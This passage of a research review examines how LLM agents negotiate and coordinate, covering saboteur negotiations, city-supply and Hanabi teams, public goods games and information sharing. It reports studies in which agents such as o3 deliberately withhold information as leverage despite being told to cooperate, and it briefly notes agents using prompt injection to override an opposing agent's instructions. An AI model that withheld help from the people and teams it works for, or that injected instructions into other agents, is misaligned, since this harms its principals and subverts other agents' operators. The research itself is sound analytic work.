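| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Two | 47.0% | 47.0–53.0% | 45.0–50.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | One | 36.5% | 43.0–48.5% | 42.5–52.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Two | 41.5% | 41.0–46.5% | 50.5–53.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | One | 45.5% | 35.5–45.0% | 58.0–68.5% |

The agents quickly learned whom to distrust. With two hard bargainers, honest agents gave the saboteur the lowest score in 82.5% to 100% of assessments by the fifth negotiation, but the scores alone never raised agreement significantly. With guidance, agreement among the Grok agents rose by up to 23 percentage points. Among the Gemini agents, it rose by up to 16 points with one hard bargainer and did not change significantly with two.

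Sarker and colleagues ran two further tests to separate the effect of the trust scores from that of the guidance. When they gave Grok agents the guidance but fixed every score at 0.5, the agreement rate with one hard bargainer was only 49.0%, and with random scores it was 55.5%. The guidance therefore works best when the scores contain real information. They also gave agents with guidance the scores that Grok agents had formed without it. This alone raised agreement by 16.5 to 30.5 points in the scenarios with one hard bargainer, so the original agents had useful information they were not using. With two hard bargainers, the gains were 3.5 to 8 points and could be due to chance.

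In many failed negotiations, an honest agent proposed a deal that all four honest agents should have accepted, but a hard bargainer and the saboteur voted against it. This happened at least once in about 90% of the failed Gemini negotiations with trust scores and two hard bargainers. The hard bargainer had usually identified the saboteur, but it recognised in only 0.8% of cases that its own vote would decide the outcome because the saboteur was certain to vote no. Gemini agents ignored or dismissed their trust scores in 74% to 94% of these decisive refusals, compared with 10% to 16% for Grok.

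The increase in agreement was a real improvement because honest agents' average gain above their fallbacks also rose, by 43% to 45% in Grok's best conditions. Sarker and colleagues left some other models out of the main analysis because those models' agreements were less meaningful. GPT-5.4 Mini without reasoning reached a deal in 99.5% of negotiations, but its rate of invalid deals, in which a party accepted less than its fallback, was 67.8%.

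Advice on using information helped Grok in these votes, but similar advice did not give the car sellers an advantage, perhaps because selling requires more planning than voting. An agent that knows who the saboteur is can improve its vote with one further inference, that everyone else must accept because the saboteur will refuse. A seller that knows the buyer wants a luxury interior still has to decide what to ask for in return, predict the buyer's answer and stick to that trade over several more offers.

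## Teams with a shared goal

Some teams of agents share a single goal, such as keeping a city supplied or cooking as many soups as possible. Mental-state prompting sometimes harms these teams, mostly because agents guess wrongly about their teammates or all adjust to one another in the same way. Stubbornness can't be the reason, since no agent has a private goal to defend. Accurate information about a teammate can help a great deal, but asking a model to think about its teammate seldom produces that information.

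### Supplying a city

Kostka and Chudziak (2026), in *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, had three agents look after a simulated city. One agent carries food, another medicine and the third security supplies. They start at a depot connected to two districts, both of which connect to a third. Each agent has up to seven turns, and on each turn it either moves to a neighbouring district or delivers supplies where it is. The team's score is the average health of the three districts at the end.

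A district uses 10 units of each resource per turn. Its health starts at 100 and falls when stocks run low:

H(t + 1) = H(t) − L(R)

Here H(t) is the district's health on turn t, and R is its stock of a resource. The loss L is 0 if R is at least 20, 5 if R is at least 10 but below 20, and 10 if R is below 10. Suppose a district has 25 units of food, receives no delivery and lacks nothing else.

| Turn | Food in stock | Health lost | Health afterwards |
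|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 15 | 5 | 95 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 85 |
| 4 | 0 | 10 | 75 |

Health never recovers, so a delivery on turn 4 can prevent further losses but can't undo the earlier ones.

The agents always wrote a message to the team and an action. In some conditions, they also wrote private beliefs about their teammates, the state of the city, or both. Asking for beliefs about teammates is a form of partner-state prompting. Asking for beliefs about the city is closer to own-state prompting because these include the agent's plans, although agents with a shared goal have no private desires to include.

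GPT-4o kept the districts healthy in all four conditions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about as well. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored lower throughout, and GPT-4o-mini fell in between. Beliefs about teammates had inconsistent effects. According to Kostka and Chudziak, the stronger models sometimes anticipated their teammates correctly, while the weaker ones often predicted wrongly and so coordinated badly. Yet the clearest gains they describe are also in weaker models. GPT-3.5 Turbo improved when it wrote beliefs about both its teammates and the city. Llama 3.1 8B did best with beliefs about teammates alone and got worse when it also had to write beliefs about the city.

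Kostka and Chudziak suggest that the extra sections impose a "cognitive load" on weaker models, but they didn't test this. A test could have agents write an equally long private text about something irrelevant. If scores fell just as much, length would be the problem. Otherwise, the more likely cause would be the false predictions, which remain in the context when the model chooses its action.

The differences are uncertain. Kostka and Chudziak plot median scores with 95% confidence intervals, and the intervals for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet largely overlap. They do not give the number of trials and leave significance tests to future work. All five models date from 2024 or earlier.

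Agents may also need little insight into their teammates to do the task. Only the food agent can deliver food, and the published rules have no penalty for two agents visiting the same district, so the food agent's best route depends mainly on where food is short. It can supply all three districts in six turns, whatever the medicine agent does. Agents need reports about districts they can't see, but the shared messages provide those, along with each agent's plans. Privately guessing a teammate's plan may therefore add little useful information, and the guess could be wrong.

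### Checking beliefs for contradictions

Kostka and Chudziak ran a logic check on the beliefs that agents wrote about the city. BDI prompts usually lack a procedure to stop an agent from holding contradictory beliefs, and this check partly restores it.

Suppose the food agent writes that it is in district 2 and will now deliver food to district 4. A language model translates this into a formal program, and a solver called Clingo checks whether the statements can all be true under the rules of the simulation. They cannot, because an agent can deliver food only in the district where it is. The system then searches for the smallest set of statements that produces the contradiction, and a language model explains the problem in plain language. The agent revises its beliefs, perhaps to say that it will move to district 4 first, and resubmits them. It has up to three attempts.

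The check prevented some logical errors, but vague wording limited its usefulness. It also can't detect a belief that is consistent but false. If the agent writes that district 4 has 30 units of food when it has 5, the check may find no contradiction, and the agent may go elsewhere. Since every agent that wrote beliefs about the city also went through the check, the experiment can't separate the value of the check from the value of writing the beliefs down.

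The card game Hanabi gives some idea of how much correct beliefs help a team. Players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of clues, and the team can score up to 25 points. Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, tested 17 models with a minimal prompt and a fuller one. The fuller prompt included strategy advice, instructions to estimate probabilities, and a list, computed by the game software, of what each player could deduce about their own cards from the clues so far.

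Models trained to reason at length generally did better with the fuller prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 2.9 points on average and o4-mini gained 0.6. Scores fell for every model without such training except Mistral Medium 3, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost about 4 points. So a scaffold can hurt a weaker model even when the beliefs in it are correct, and false predictions can't explain that harm. This lends some support to the cognitive load explanation, although the strategy advice could also have lowered the scores.

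The list alone did not raise Grok-3-mini's average score. In ten runs of a single five-player game, the model averaged 15.4 points without the list and 14.5 with a prompt from an earlier benchmark that included it. It averaged 16.1 with the fuller prompt, which told it to use the list to calculate probabilities.

Ramesh and colleagues then had four of the best models keep their own notes on what each player knew, instead of receiving the list. The average score fell by about 1.2 points for o3, 2.1 for Grok-3-mini and 3.7 for both o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models made mistakes tracking the game, and a mistake in one turn's notes can carry over to the next. A consistency check like Kostka and Chudziak's would catch only mistakes that contradicted something else.

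### Choosing teammates by how predictable they are

An agent can also reason about its teammates in more depth by considering how they will react to its actions. Shao, Yuan and colleagues (2024) tested whether this helps in an early study, *Cognitive Insights and Stable Coalition Matching for Fostering Multi-Agent Cooperation*. They built software teams of one project manager and four engineers, all language-model agents. A level-1 manager predicts what the engineers will do and writes an instruction. A level-2 manager also predicts how they will respond to that instruction, then writes another.

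Shao and colleagues measured cooperation as the percentage of engineers whose actions the manager had predicted closely enough. The table shows this score after five rounds of work on problems from the programming benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP.

| Model | HumanEval, level 1 | HumanEval, level 2 | MBPP, level 1 | MBPP, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.8 | 48.0 | 35.8 | 35.8 |
| GLM-4 | 63.3 | 60.8 | 85.2 | 86.3 |
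| Llama 3 70B | 75.0 | 73.5 | 85.3 | 82.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 84.7 | 80.6 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 67.1 | 57.2 | 48.6 | 54.4 |

Shao and colleagues conclude that deeper reasoning made managers less cooperative, possibly because they overthought. The HumanEval scores fit this conclusion, but on MBPP level 1 was ahead with only one of five models. The score also measures prediction rather than cooperation, and a level-2 manager has to predict reactions to an instruction, which may just be harder. In a debate example, they label a level-2 agent's plan to raise new issues as overthinking, though a teammate who avoids repeating the others' arguments could well be useful.

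To improve cooperation, they let agents choose partners by how well they had predicted them. Agent i prefers partner j to partner m if

‖b_i(a_j) − a_j‖ ≤ ε and ‖b_i(a_m) − a_m‖ > ε

Here a_j is what j actually did, b_i(a_j) is what i expected j to do, the bars measure the distance between the two, and ε is the largest acceptable error. The system looks for a stable matching, one in which no two agents would both rather work with each other than with their current partners. If an agent's error about its partner later exceeds ε, it asks for a new match. Another version of the rule breaks ties in favour of the agent with more skill at the task.

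In the programming teams, only the manager makes predictions, so under the rule it chooses the engineers it predicts most accurately. With this rule, the level-2 managers' HumanEval scores after five rounds rose from 48–81%, depending on the model, to 81–98%.

Much of this rise may come from the selection rule itself, because the rule selects engineers on the same measure used for the score. A manager that correctly predicts three engineers out of four scores 75%. If it drops the fourth and the score covers only the remaining three, it scores 100%, though nobody has behaved any differently. For every model, more than half of the level-2 manager's gain was already present in the first round, which fits selection better than a gradual improvement in teamwork.

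The quality of the code is better evidence. The standard MetaGPT system, which Shao and colleagues extended, had a first-attempt pass rate of 85.4% on HumanEval. The rate was 87.2% with a level-1 manager and the matching rule, and 90.0% with a level-2 manager and the rule. Gains on MBPP were similar. However, there is no pass rate for managers that predicted their engineers but had no matching rule, so the improvement could come from either the predictions or the rule.

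The rule for choosing speakers made little difference in debates. A side whose members reasoned at different levels won 64.4% of the time when speakers were chosen at random and 68.9% when they were chosen by the rule. These percentages correspond to 29 and 31 wins out of 45, but Shao and colleagues describe running 11 debates.

### When everyone makes the same adjustment

Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, offer a better explanation of why deeper reasoning can fail. How well an agent's depth of reasoning fits with its partner's matters more than the depth itself. For example, two people who meet in a narrow corridor can block each other because both step to the same side to let the other pass.

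Their simplest test is a 15-round game in which two agents each choose A or B. Both get 5 points if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same, so the maximum is 75 points each. Every game starts from a failure, for example with both on A. The agents, which run on Llama 3.3 70B, reason at three levels:

- A level-0 agent doesn't predict its partner's move. It sees that the partner last chose A, so it switches to B.
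- A level-1 agent assumes that its partner is at level 0 and will switch, so it stays on A.
- A level-2 agent assumes that its partner is at level 1 and will stay, so it switches to B.

Two level-1 agents therefore both stay on A forever, each waiting for the other to move, while two level-0 agents switch together every time. Mu and colleagues found the same pattern in a grid where two agents must pass each other in a narrow space, and in Overcooked, a cooking game where they share a kitchen.

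| Levels of the two agents | Points in the A/B game (out of 75) | Steps to cross the narrow grid (limit 30) | Steps to deliver a soup (limit 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 30.0 | 100.0 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 30.0 | 96.4 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 30.0 | 83.5 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 | 30.0 | 95.0 |
| 0 and 1 | 75 | 8.1 | 44.2 |
| 1 and 2 | 75 | 7.1 | 48.9 |

In the A/B game, agents always failed without partner modelling, always succeeded when one agent used it, and failed again when both did. Sotopia showed nearly the opposite pattern, with agents that wrote about mental states doing best when their partners did too. However, agents in Sotopia can talk and agree on who will give way.

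Mu and colleagues also built an adaptive agent that tracks how well each level predicts its partner's moves, then acts on the prediction of the level that has been most accurate so far. With fixed partners, it scored at least 70 out of 75. But two such agents paired with each other scored 0, because both adapted in the same way at the same time. A version that chose among the levels at random, favouring the more accurate ones, scored 68 on average when paired with a copy of itself.

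Randomness may explain much of that last result. Two agents that tossed a coin after every failure and repeated their choice after every success would average 70 points without modelling each other. The failures also depend on the set-up, which is symmetrical and allows only one matching response to each move by a partner. When Mu and colleagues added a third option and made the model's choices more random, two level-1 agents averaged 54 points, and a level-1 agent with a level-2 partner averaged 46.5.

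Larger groups can get stuck in the same way. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) uses a guessing game in which ten agents each name a whole number, and the total must equal a hidden target. The agents can't communicate, and after each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. Suppose the target is 304. If all ten agents say 30, the total is 300, and if all say 31, it is 310, so they can't succeed if they always name the same number as each other. They could reach the target if, for example, six said 30 and four said 31.

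Riedl gave GPT-4.1 agents plain instructions, individual personas, or personas plus an instruction to think about what the others might do, with 200 groups in each condition. With the added instruction, more groups developed stable differences between agents, and the agents' guesses were more closely tied to how the group's error changed, but success rates did not differ significantly. In tests with other models, Llama 3.1 8B agents mostly kept alternating between overshooting and undershooting, and Qwen3 agents sometimes reasoned endlessly as they tried to reconcile their own search strategy with the group's feedback.

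Training helped more than the instruction did. Ramesh and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on rated Hanabi moves and then tested it on Riedl's game with plain instructions. Its success rate rose from 61% to 73%, and a repeat of the test gave a similar gain.

### What accurate information is worth

In *ToM2Vec*, Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues (2026) measured how much worse agents do with a partner-state prompt than when they know what their partner is thinking. Two Qwen3-8B agents played Overcooked in three kitchens, and the table gives the average score.

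| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Plain agent | 94.7 |
| Prompted to reason about the partner | 96.4 |
| Three lines of general reasoning, then a majority vote | 98.7 |
| Trained to describe the partner's reasoning in words | 97.6 |
| Trained to predict the partner's reasoning as vectors | 106.7 |
| Given the partner's actual intention and next action | 117.7 |

Real information about the partner added 23 points, while the prompt added only 1.7. In the most cramped kitchen, the prompted agent did slightly worse than the plain one, but the difference was small enough that it could be chance. General reasoning with a vote did at least as well as reasoning about the partner, so the small gain from the prompt may not come from its mental-state content.

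The prompt had little effect because it barely improved the agent's guesses about its partner. Sivakumaran and colleagues tested these guesses with six-option multiple-choice questions. With the prompt, the agent's accuracy rose from 53% to 55% on the partner's current aim and from 55% to 56% on the partner's next action. It fell from 42% to 40% on what the partner believed the agent was trying to do.

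The prompt's results in other cooperative games were mixed. Hanabi scores rose from 8.9 to 9.6. In a game where two agents corner an opponent, the success rate rose from 67% to 100%, but over only six games. In a game where agents repair generators and escape, the success rate stayed at 75%.

Real information helped the cooks, whereas agents in the car negotiations gained little from knowing the other side's priorities. Cooks who share a goal can act on such knowledge without working out a trade. If one is about to fetch a dish, the other should do something else. The cooks also learned their partner's next action, which is more immediately useful than a list of what the partner wants.

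Before acting, the most successful trained agent expresses its prediction as ten vectors rather than in words. Training has pushed these vectors towards the internal states of a partner's model as that partner reasons. Sivakumaran and colleagues argue that a written description tends to commit an agent to one guess, whereas vectors can represent several possibilities at once.

They also paired agents with GPT-5.4, a much stronger partner that neither kind of agent had trained with. An untrained Qwen3-8B averaged about 167 points with GPT-5.4 and 96 with another Qwen3-8B. The trained agent averaged 17 points more with GPT-5.4 than the untrained one.

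## Longer reasoning and plain instructions to cooperate

Filling in a mental-state template makes an agent reason more before it acts, and the extra reasoning alone might change its behavior. Ordinary reasoning, with no mental-state headings, can sharply reduce cooperation in games where the prompt leaves the agent's goal open. However, the effect varies a lot between models, and two other studies found little consistent difference when agents reasoned more or less. Instructions about how to treat the other party can matter more than how long the agent reasons.

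### Reasoning about a shared pot

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tested GPT-4o in a public goods game. Four players each start with 100 points and either keep them or put them into a shared pot. The pot doubles, and all four players split it equally, whether or not they contributed. The table shows how many points a player ends up with.

| Other players who contribute | If the player contributes | If the player keeps its points |
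|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 150 |
| 2 | 150 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 250 |

Each contribution adds 200 points to the pot, but only 50 come back to the contributor. A player therefore always ends with 50 more points by keeping theirs than by contributing, although all four end with 200 if everybody contributes and with 100 if nobody does. Li and Shirado's prompt doesn't specify whether the model should maximise its own points or the group's, and it describes the best strategy, the level of trust and any future interaction as uncertain.

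GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly. When Li and Shirado made it write five or six reasoning steps first, the contribution rate fell by roughly 60%, and with 15 steps it was 33%. In one five-step trial, the model clarified its objective, worked out the consequences of each choice, compared them, and then considered uncertainty and its own self-interest. The prompt had not mentioned self-interest.

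In a second test, GPT-4o gave an answer and was then told to reflect on it, consider the outcomes and respond again. Its contribution rate fell by 57.7%. This must be a relative fall, to about 41%, because with 100 trials per condition a fall in percentage points would be a whole number. The result is weaker evidence about reasoning, because asking for a second answer may suggest that the first was wrong. GPT-4o nearly always contributed at first, so almost any change of mind would reduce cooperation, and choosing at random the second time would lower the rate to about half. The 15-step result is harder to explain this way because 33% is well below half.

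### Models that reason before answering

Li and Shirado also compared five pairs of models, each with one model that answers directly and one that reasons first. In the dictator game, the model decides how many of its 100 points to give to a partner who has none. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player either keeps 100 points or gives them to the other, who receives double. Each cell shows the direct model's result, then the reasoning model's.

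| Pair | Share given in dictator game | Cooperation in Prisoner's Dilemma | Contributions to public good |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1 | 50%, 42% | 95%, 16% | 96%, 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 47%, 30% | 96%, 3% | 100%, 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 49%, 28% | 3%, 0% | 23%, 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking | 41%, 32% | 100%, 96% | 99%, 93% |
| Qwen3-30B, with extended thinking | 50%, 10% | 100%, 0% | 64%, 0% |

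The reasoning model cooperated less in every pair, but the size of the difference varied widely. The Claude and Qwen pairs are the most informative because they compare a model with its own thinking mode, while the other pairs may also differ in training. Thinking eliminated Qwen's cooperation in the last two games and barely changed Claude's. A model can still cooperate while reasoning, and it can defect when answering directly, as DeepSeek-V3 did.

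The cooperative choice was always Option A, which may have exaggerated some of the differences. A model that tended to pick the first option when it answered quickly would look cooperative. However, option order can't explain the dictator game results, because the model names an amount in that game. Li and Shirado recommend that later experiments vary the order.

Three more games tested whether models would give up points to punish somebody. In the first, the model has given points to a partner who gave nothing back, and can spend 6 points to remove 30 from that partner. Reasoning models did this less often in all five pairs, with Qwen's rate falling from 96% to 57%. In the second, the model can punish a player who took points from somebody else. GPT-4o did so in 98% of trials and o1 in 59%, but DeepSeek and Claude punished slightly more often when they reasoned. The third was an ultimatum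 game, where results were also mixed for the smallest offer a model would accept.

Keeping points might be the better decision for a player, so Li and Shirado had GPT-4o and o1 play ten rounds of the public goods game in groups of four, with 100 runs for each mixture of the two. Groups of GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of o1 agents earned 740. These figures appear to be how much more each group earned than it would have by keeping everything. The maximum gain is 4,000 points, because the group has 40 chances to contribute and each contribution adds 100 points to its total.

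In mixed groups, o1 agents earned more than GPT-4o agents, at least in the early rounds, because they kept their own points and still received a share of the pot. GPT-4o agents then contributed less. In groups with two agents of each model, the contribution rate started at 57.5% and settled below 50%, even though the o1 agents became somewhat more generous. Groups with more o1 agents earned less overall.

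### Withholding help that costs nothing

In a public goods game, a player gains by withholding its points. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes an experiment without that motive. Ten agents running on the same model work for 20 rounds, with 100 pieces of information divided among them. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task needs four pieces. Agents can request and send any number of pieces without penalty, and a sender keeps its own copy. A public directory shows who holds what.

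An agent earns revenue only from the tasks it completes itself, but the prompt tells all the agents to cooperate and maximise the total revenue. The best policy, which is easy to work out, is to ask for every missing piece, answer every request and submit each task as soon as it is complete. A program that follows this policy finishes about 204 tasks.

To find out why agents fell short, the researchers automated half of the exchange at a time. In one condition, the system made all the requests, and the agents decided whether to answer them. In the other, the system answered all the requests, and the agents had to ask for pieces and submit tasks. The table gives output as a percentage of the program's output. The response rate is the number of truthful answers as a percentage of requests, and can exceed 100% if agents send pieces that nobody requested.

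| Model | Normal output | Response rate | Output with automatic requests | Output with automatic answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 108.1 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 87.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 94.6 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 52.0 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 45.4 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 65.9 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
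| o3 | 16.9 | 60.1 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 77.0 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

The o3 agents reached 94.9% when the system answered requests for them, so they could clearly ask for information and submit tasks. Their output was poor when they had to answer one another. Gemini 2.5 Flash agents shared information well but often failed to ask for it or submit tasks.

Yadav, Black and Sourbut also searched 8,807 of the agents' private thoughts for explicit plans to withhold information or use it as leverage. They found such plans in 39.3% of o3's thoughts, 0.3% of GPT-4.1-mini's and none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. Words such as "leverage", "bargaining position" and "trade" appeared 27.1 times per 1,000 words in o3's thoughts, 14.1 times in GPT-5-mini's, 1.7 times in Claude Sonnet 4's and 0.9 times in Gemini 2.5 Pro's. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining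 chip", although the task had no market.

The researchers conclude that these agents understood the task and deliberately withheld information. That is plausible for o3, but one of its thoughts suggests some confusion. The agent planned to wait for replies before sending anything "so I can retain what I need", as if sending a piece meant losing it. The evidence is even weaker for o3-mini. Its agents answered 94.6% of requests under normal conditions, and their output collapsed only when the system flooded them with automatic requests. They may have failed to work through a long list rather than chosen to withhold information.

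The paper's title also suggests a stronger pattern than the results support. Across the eight models, the correlation between output and general capability, measured by a public leaderboard, was only 0.16. Gemini 2.5 Pro reasons before it answers and was the most cooperative model, so this experiment does not show that reasoning itself is responsible.

### Where extra reasoning made little difference

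*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) varied the amount of reasoning within the same model. Tacit coordination means making matching choices without communicating. For example, two people who must name the same number between 1 and 100 often succeed by choosing 1, 50 or 100, because those numbers stand out.

The researchers gave such questions to GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, which have low, medium and high reasoning settings. More reasoning did not clearly improve coordination and sometimes made it worse. The larger model often wrote an elaborate justification and then chose the first option. The options were in random order, so this was a poor way to match another player.

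They also tested the models in the Bargaining Table, a game with conflicting interests. For each disk on a board, two players each choose who should get it. If they choose the same player, that player receives the disk's value. If they disagree, both lose 20% of it. The models played against choices recorded from people in an earlier experiment. Each cell shows the model's average points, then the human player's, averaged over the two model sizes.

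| Prompt | Low reasoning | Medium reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 28.2, 24.9 | 28.3, 26.8 | 29.0, 24.6 |
| Cooperative | 29.4, 24.9 | 29.7, 25.9 | 29.5, 25.7 |
| Greedy | 25.6, 21.1 | 26.8, 24.3 | 26.5, 24.5 |

With the plain and cooperative prompts, the reasoning setting changed the model's average score by less than a point and the human player's by at most about two points. The greedy prompt reduced the model's score by 1.6 to 2.6 points compared with the plain one, because claiming a disk that the other player also wants lowers both players' scores. Extra reasoning helped a little under the greedy prompt.

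Model size had a bigger effect on the other player's score. With the plain prompt, people averaged 18.8 points against the 20B model and 32.0 against the 120B model, while both models averaged about 28.5. Because the people's choices were already fixed, the game can't show how they would have reacted to a greedy opponent.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, also compared a model with and without reasoning, but told every agent to maximise its own points. They tested Gemini 3 Flash in both modes, along with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, in four one-round games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a three-player public goods game. All the newer models nearly always defected, whether they reasoned or not. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three games but contributed in only about 20% of public goods games.

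Defecting is the right choice under that instruction, because only the agent's own points count and no later round follows. The results are therefore compatible with those of Li and Shirado, whose prompt left the goal open. Li and Shirado's models may have adopted a selfish goal while reasoning, whereas Tewolde and colleagues' models had one from the start. Without reasoning or a stated goal, GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials, so the instruction and the chain-of-thought prompt in *CoopEval* may both help explain its much lower rate there.

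### Making cooperation worthwhile

Selfish agents can still cooperate if cooperation pays. Tewolde and colleagues added four kinds of mechanism to the same games:

- **Repetition:** the same players meet again, with an 80% chance of another round each time.
- **Reputation:** players change partners every round but can see how a new partner behaved before.
- **Mediation:** players can let a mediator choose for them under rules that everyone knows in advance. It might cooperate if both players delegate to it and defect if only one does.
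- **Contracts:** players can agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

In *CoopEval*'s Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets 0. If they sign a contract requiring a lone defector to give its partner 2 points, the defector ends up with 1 and the cooperator with 2. Cooperating then earns 2 and defecting earns 1 whatever the other player does, so a selfish player should cooperate.

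The agents proposed the mediators and contracts, then voted on which one to use. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The second column gives the result with all pairings of the six agents weighted equally. The third gives the result after a simulation in which agents that earned more became more common.

| Mechanism | Average | After selection | Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning |
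|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | – | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.23 | – | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.06 | 1.14 |

Contracts and mediation worked best and reputation worked worst, but the exact ranking is uncertain because results varied considerably between games. With reasoning, Gemini's payoffs were slightly higher under some mechanisms and slightly lower under others. Payoffs are an imperfect measure of an individual agent's cooperation. For example, Gemini's scores above 1 under contracts mean that it received more from the payments than it would have from universal cooperation, at other players' expense.

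Tewolde and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to classify the agents' written reasons. The agents mostly cited their own interests and what rational players would do, even when they cooperated. Agents that reason at length towards a selfish goal can therefore cooperate if the rules reward it. Reputation may have failed because the agents did not reward good behaviour. They cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record.

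Selection also favoured cooperation only when a mechanism was in place. Without one, agents that cooperated earned less and disappeared, and payoffs fell from 0.07 to 0.02. Under repetition, mediation and contracts, the surviving agents cooperated almost all the time. This result is more hopeful than the decline in Li and Shirado's mixed groups, though their prompt did not tell the agents how likely another round was.

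### Telling agents to cooperate

Yadav, Black and Sourbut told all the agents in their information-sharing experiment to cooperate, yet some performed badly. In one condition, the researchers added an explicit protocol for agents to request everything they needed, send whatever others requested and submit completed tasks at once. In another, they left out the protocol and paid agents $1,000 for every piece of information they shared, a tenth of the value of a task.

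| Model | Change in output with protocol | Change in output with payment |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | +82.6% | +190.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | +99.3% | +74.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +78.0% | +46.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | +64.4% | +20.3% |
| o3-mini | +25.3% | +19.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +20.6% | +9.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +5.9% | -4.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2.4% | +1.1% |

The protocol helped every model, so part of the problem was that "cooperate" did not tell agents what to do. The payment helped o3 more than the protocol did, raising its output from about 34 tasks to 100, but that is half of what the simple program achieved. Yadav, Black and Sourbut suggest that protocols help agents that lack skill and payments help agents that are unwilling to share. GPT-5-mini doesn't fully fit this explanation, because it performed well when the system answered requests for it but gained more from the protocol than from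 the payment.

Jiang and Akçakır (2025), in *Explicit Cooperation Shapes Human-Like Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation*, had agents negotiate in roles where each side had a fallback. Without an explicit instruction to cooperate, the agents' success rate was 50–80% lower than with one, and 50–60% lower than the rates earlier studies had reported for people. If instructed agents succeeded in 80 out of 100 negotiations, for example, a relative fall of 50–80% would leave between 16 and 40 successes.

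Jiang and Akçakır also tried to encourage cooperation indirectly by giving the agents personality traits. Agreeableness had a marginal effect, and the other traits had no systematic effect. Assigning traits was therefore much less effective than telling the agents to cooperate.

How much the instruction matters probably depends on the model and the scenario. In Cosentino and colleagues' car negotiations, where agreement was fairly easy, most pairs reached a deal even when the prompt advised an agent to use leverage. Agents can also have a high success rate but make bad deals, as GPT-5.4 Mini did in Sarker and colleagues' project negotiations.

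### Warm and dominant negotiators

In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of instructions by holding a competition. They recruited 253 people to write prompts for negotiating agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini, and had every agent negotiate with every other. In one scenario, the sale of a chair, the two sides bargained only over the price. The others, between a landlord and a tenant and between a recruiter and a job candidate, had several issues on which the two sides could trade concessions.

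The first version of the paper covered about 120,000 negotiations. MIT Sloan (2026) has since announced the paper's publication in *PNAS* and, in its article on the competition, gives a total of more than 180,000.

GPT-4.5 rated how strongly each prompt emphasised warmth, meaning friendliness, empathy and an understanding of the other side's needs. The researchers rated dominance separately, so a prompt could score highly on both. The table shows the first version's results for warm agents.

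| Outcome | What it measures | Result for warm agents |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | How often a negotiation ends in a deal | Higher in both kinds of scenario |
| Value claimed | How much an agent gets for itself | Higher over all multi-issue negotiations, but lower when a deal was reached |
| Value created | How much both sides get in total | Higher over all multi-issue negotiations, with no significant difference when a deal was reached |
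| Subjective value | How the other side feels about the negotiation afterwards | Higher in both kinds of scenario |

In the multi-issue negotiations, warm agents earned more mainly because they reached agreement more often, which more than made up for what they conceded in each deal. Warmth did not noticeably help agents find better trades when they would have agreed anyway.

Dominant agents claimed more value in the deals they completed. That comparison leaves out failed negotiations, so they may not have earned more overall.

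The subjective ratings came from other agents, but when people negotiated with the competition's agents, their ratings correlated moderately with the agents' ratings (0.54). The link between warmth and success may not be causal, because participants wrote their own prompts, and those who asked for warmth may also have given better advice about preparation or concessions.

Deliberation also helped in the competition. Vaccaro and colleagues list chain-of-thought reasoning among the effective techniques that ordinary negotiation theory does not cover. The winning agent combined standard negotiation preparation with AI-specific techniques. Another effective technique was prompt injection, in which one agent's message contains text meant to override the other agent's instructions. An agent that gains value through prompt injection is a more successful negotiator but not a more cooperative one.

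## Why an agent that states its own goals may stop compromising

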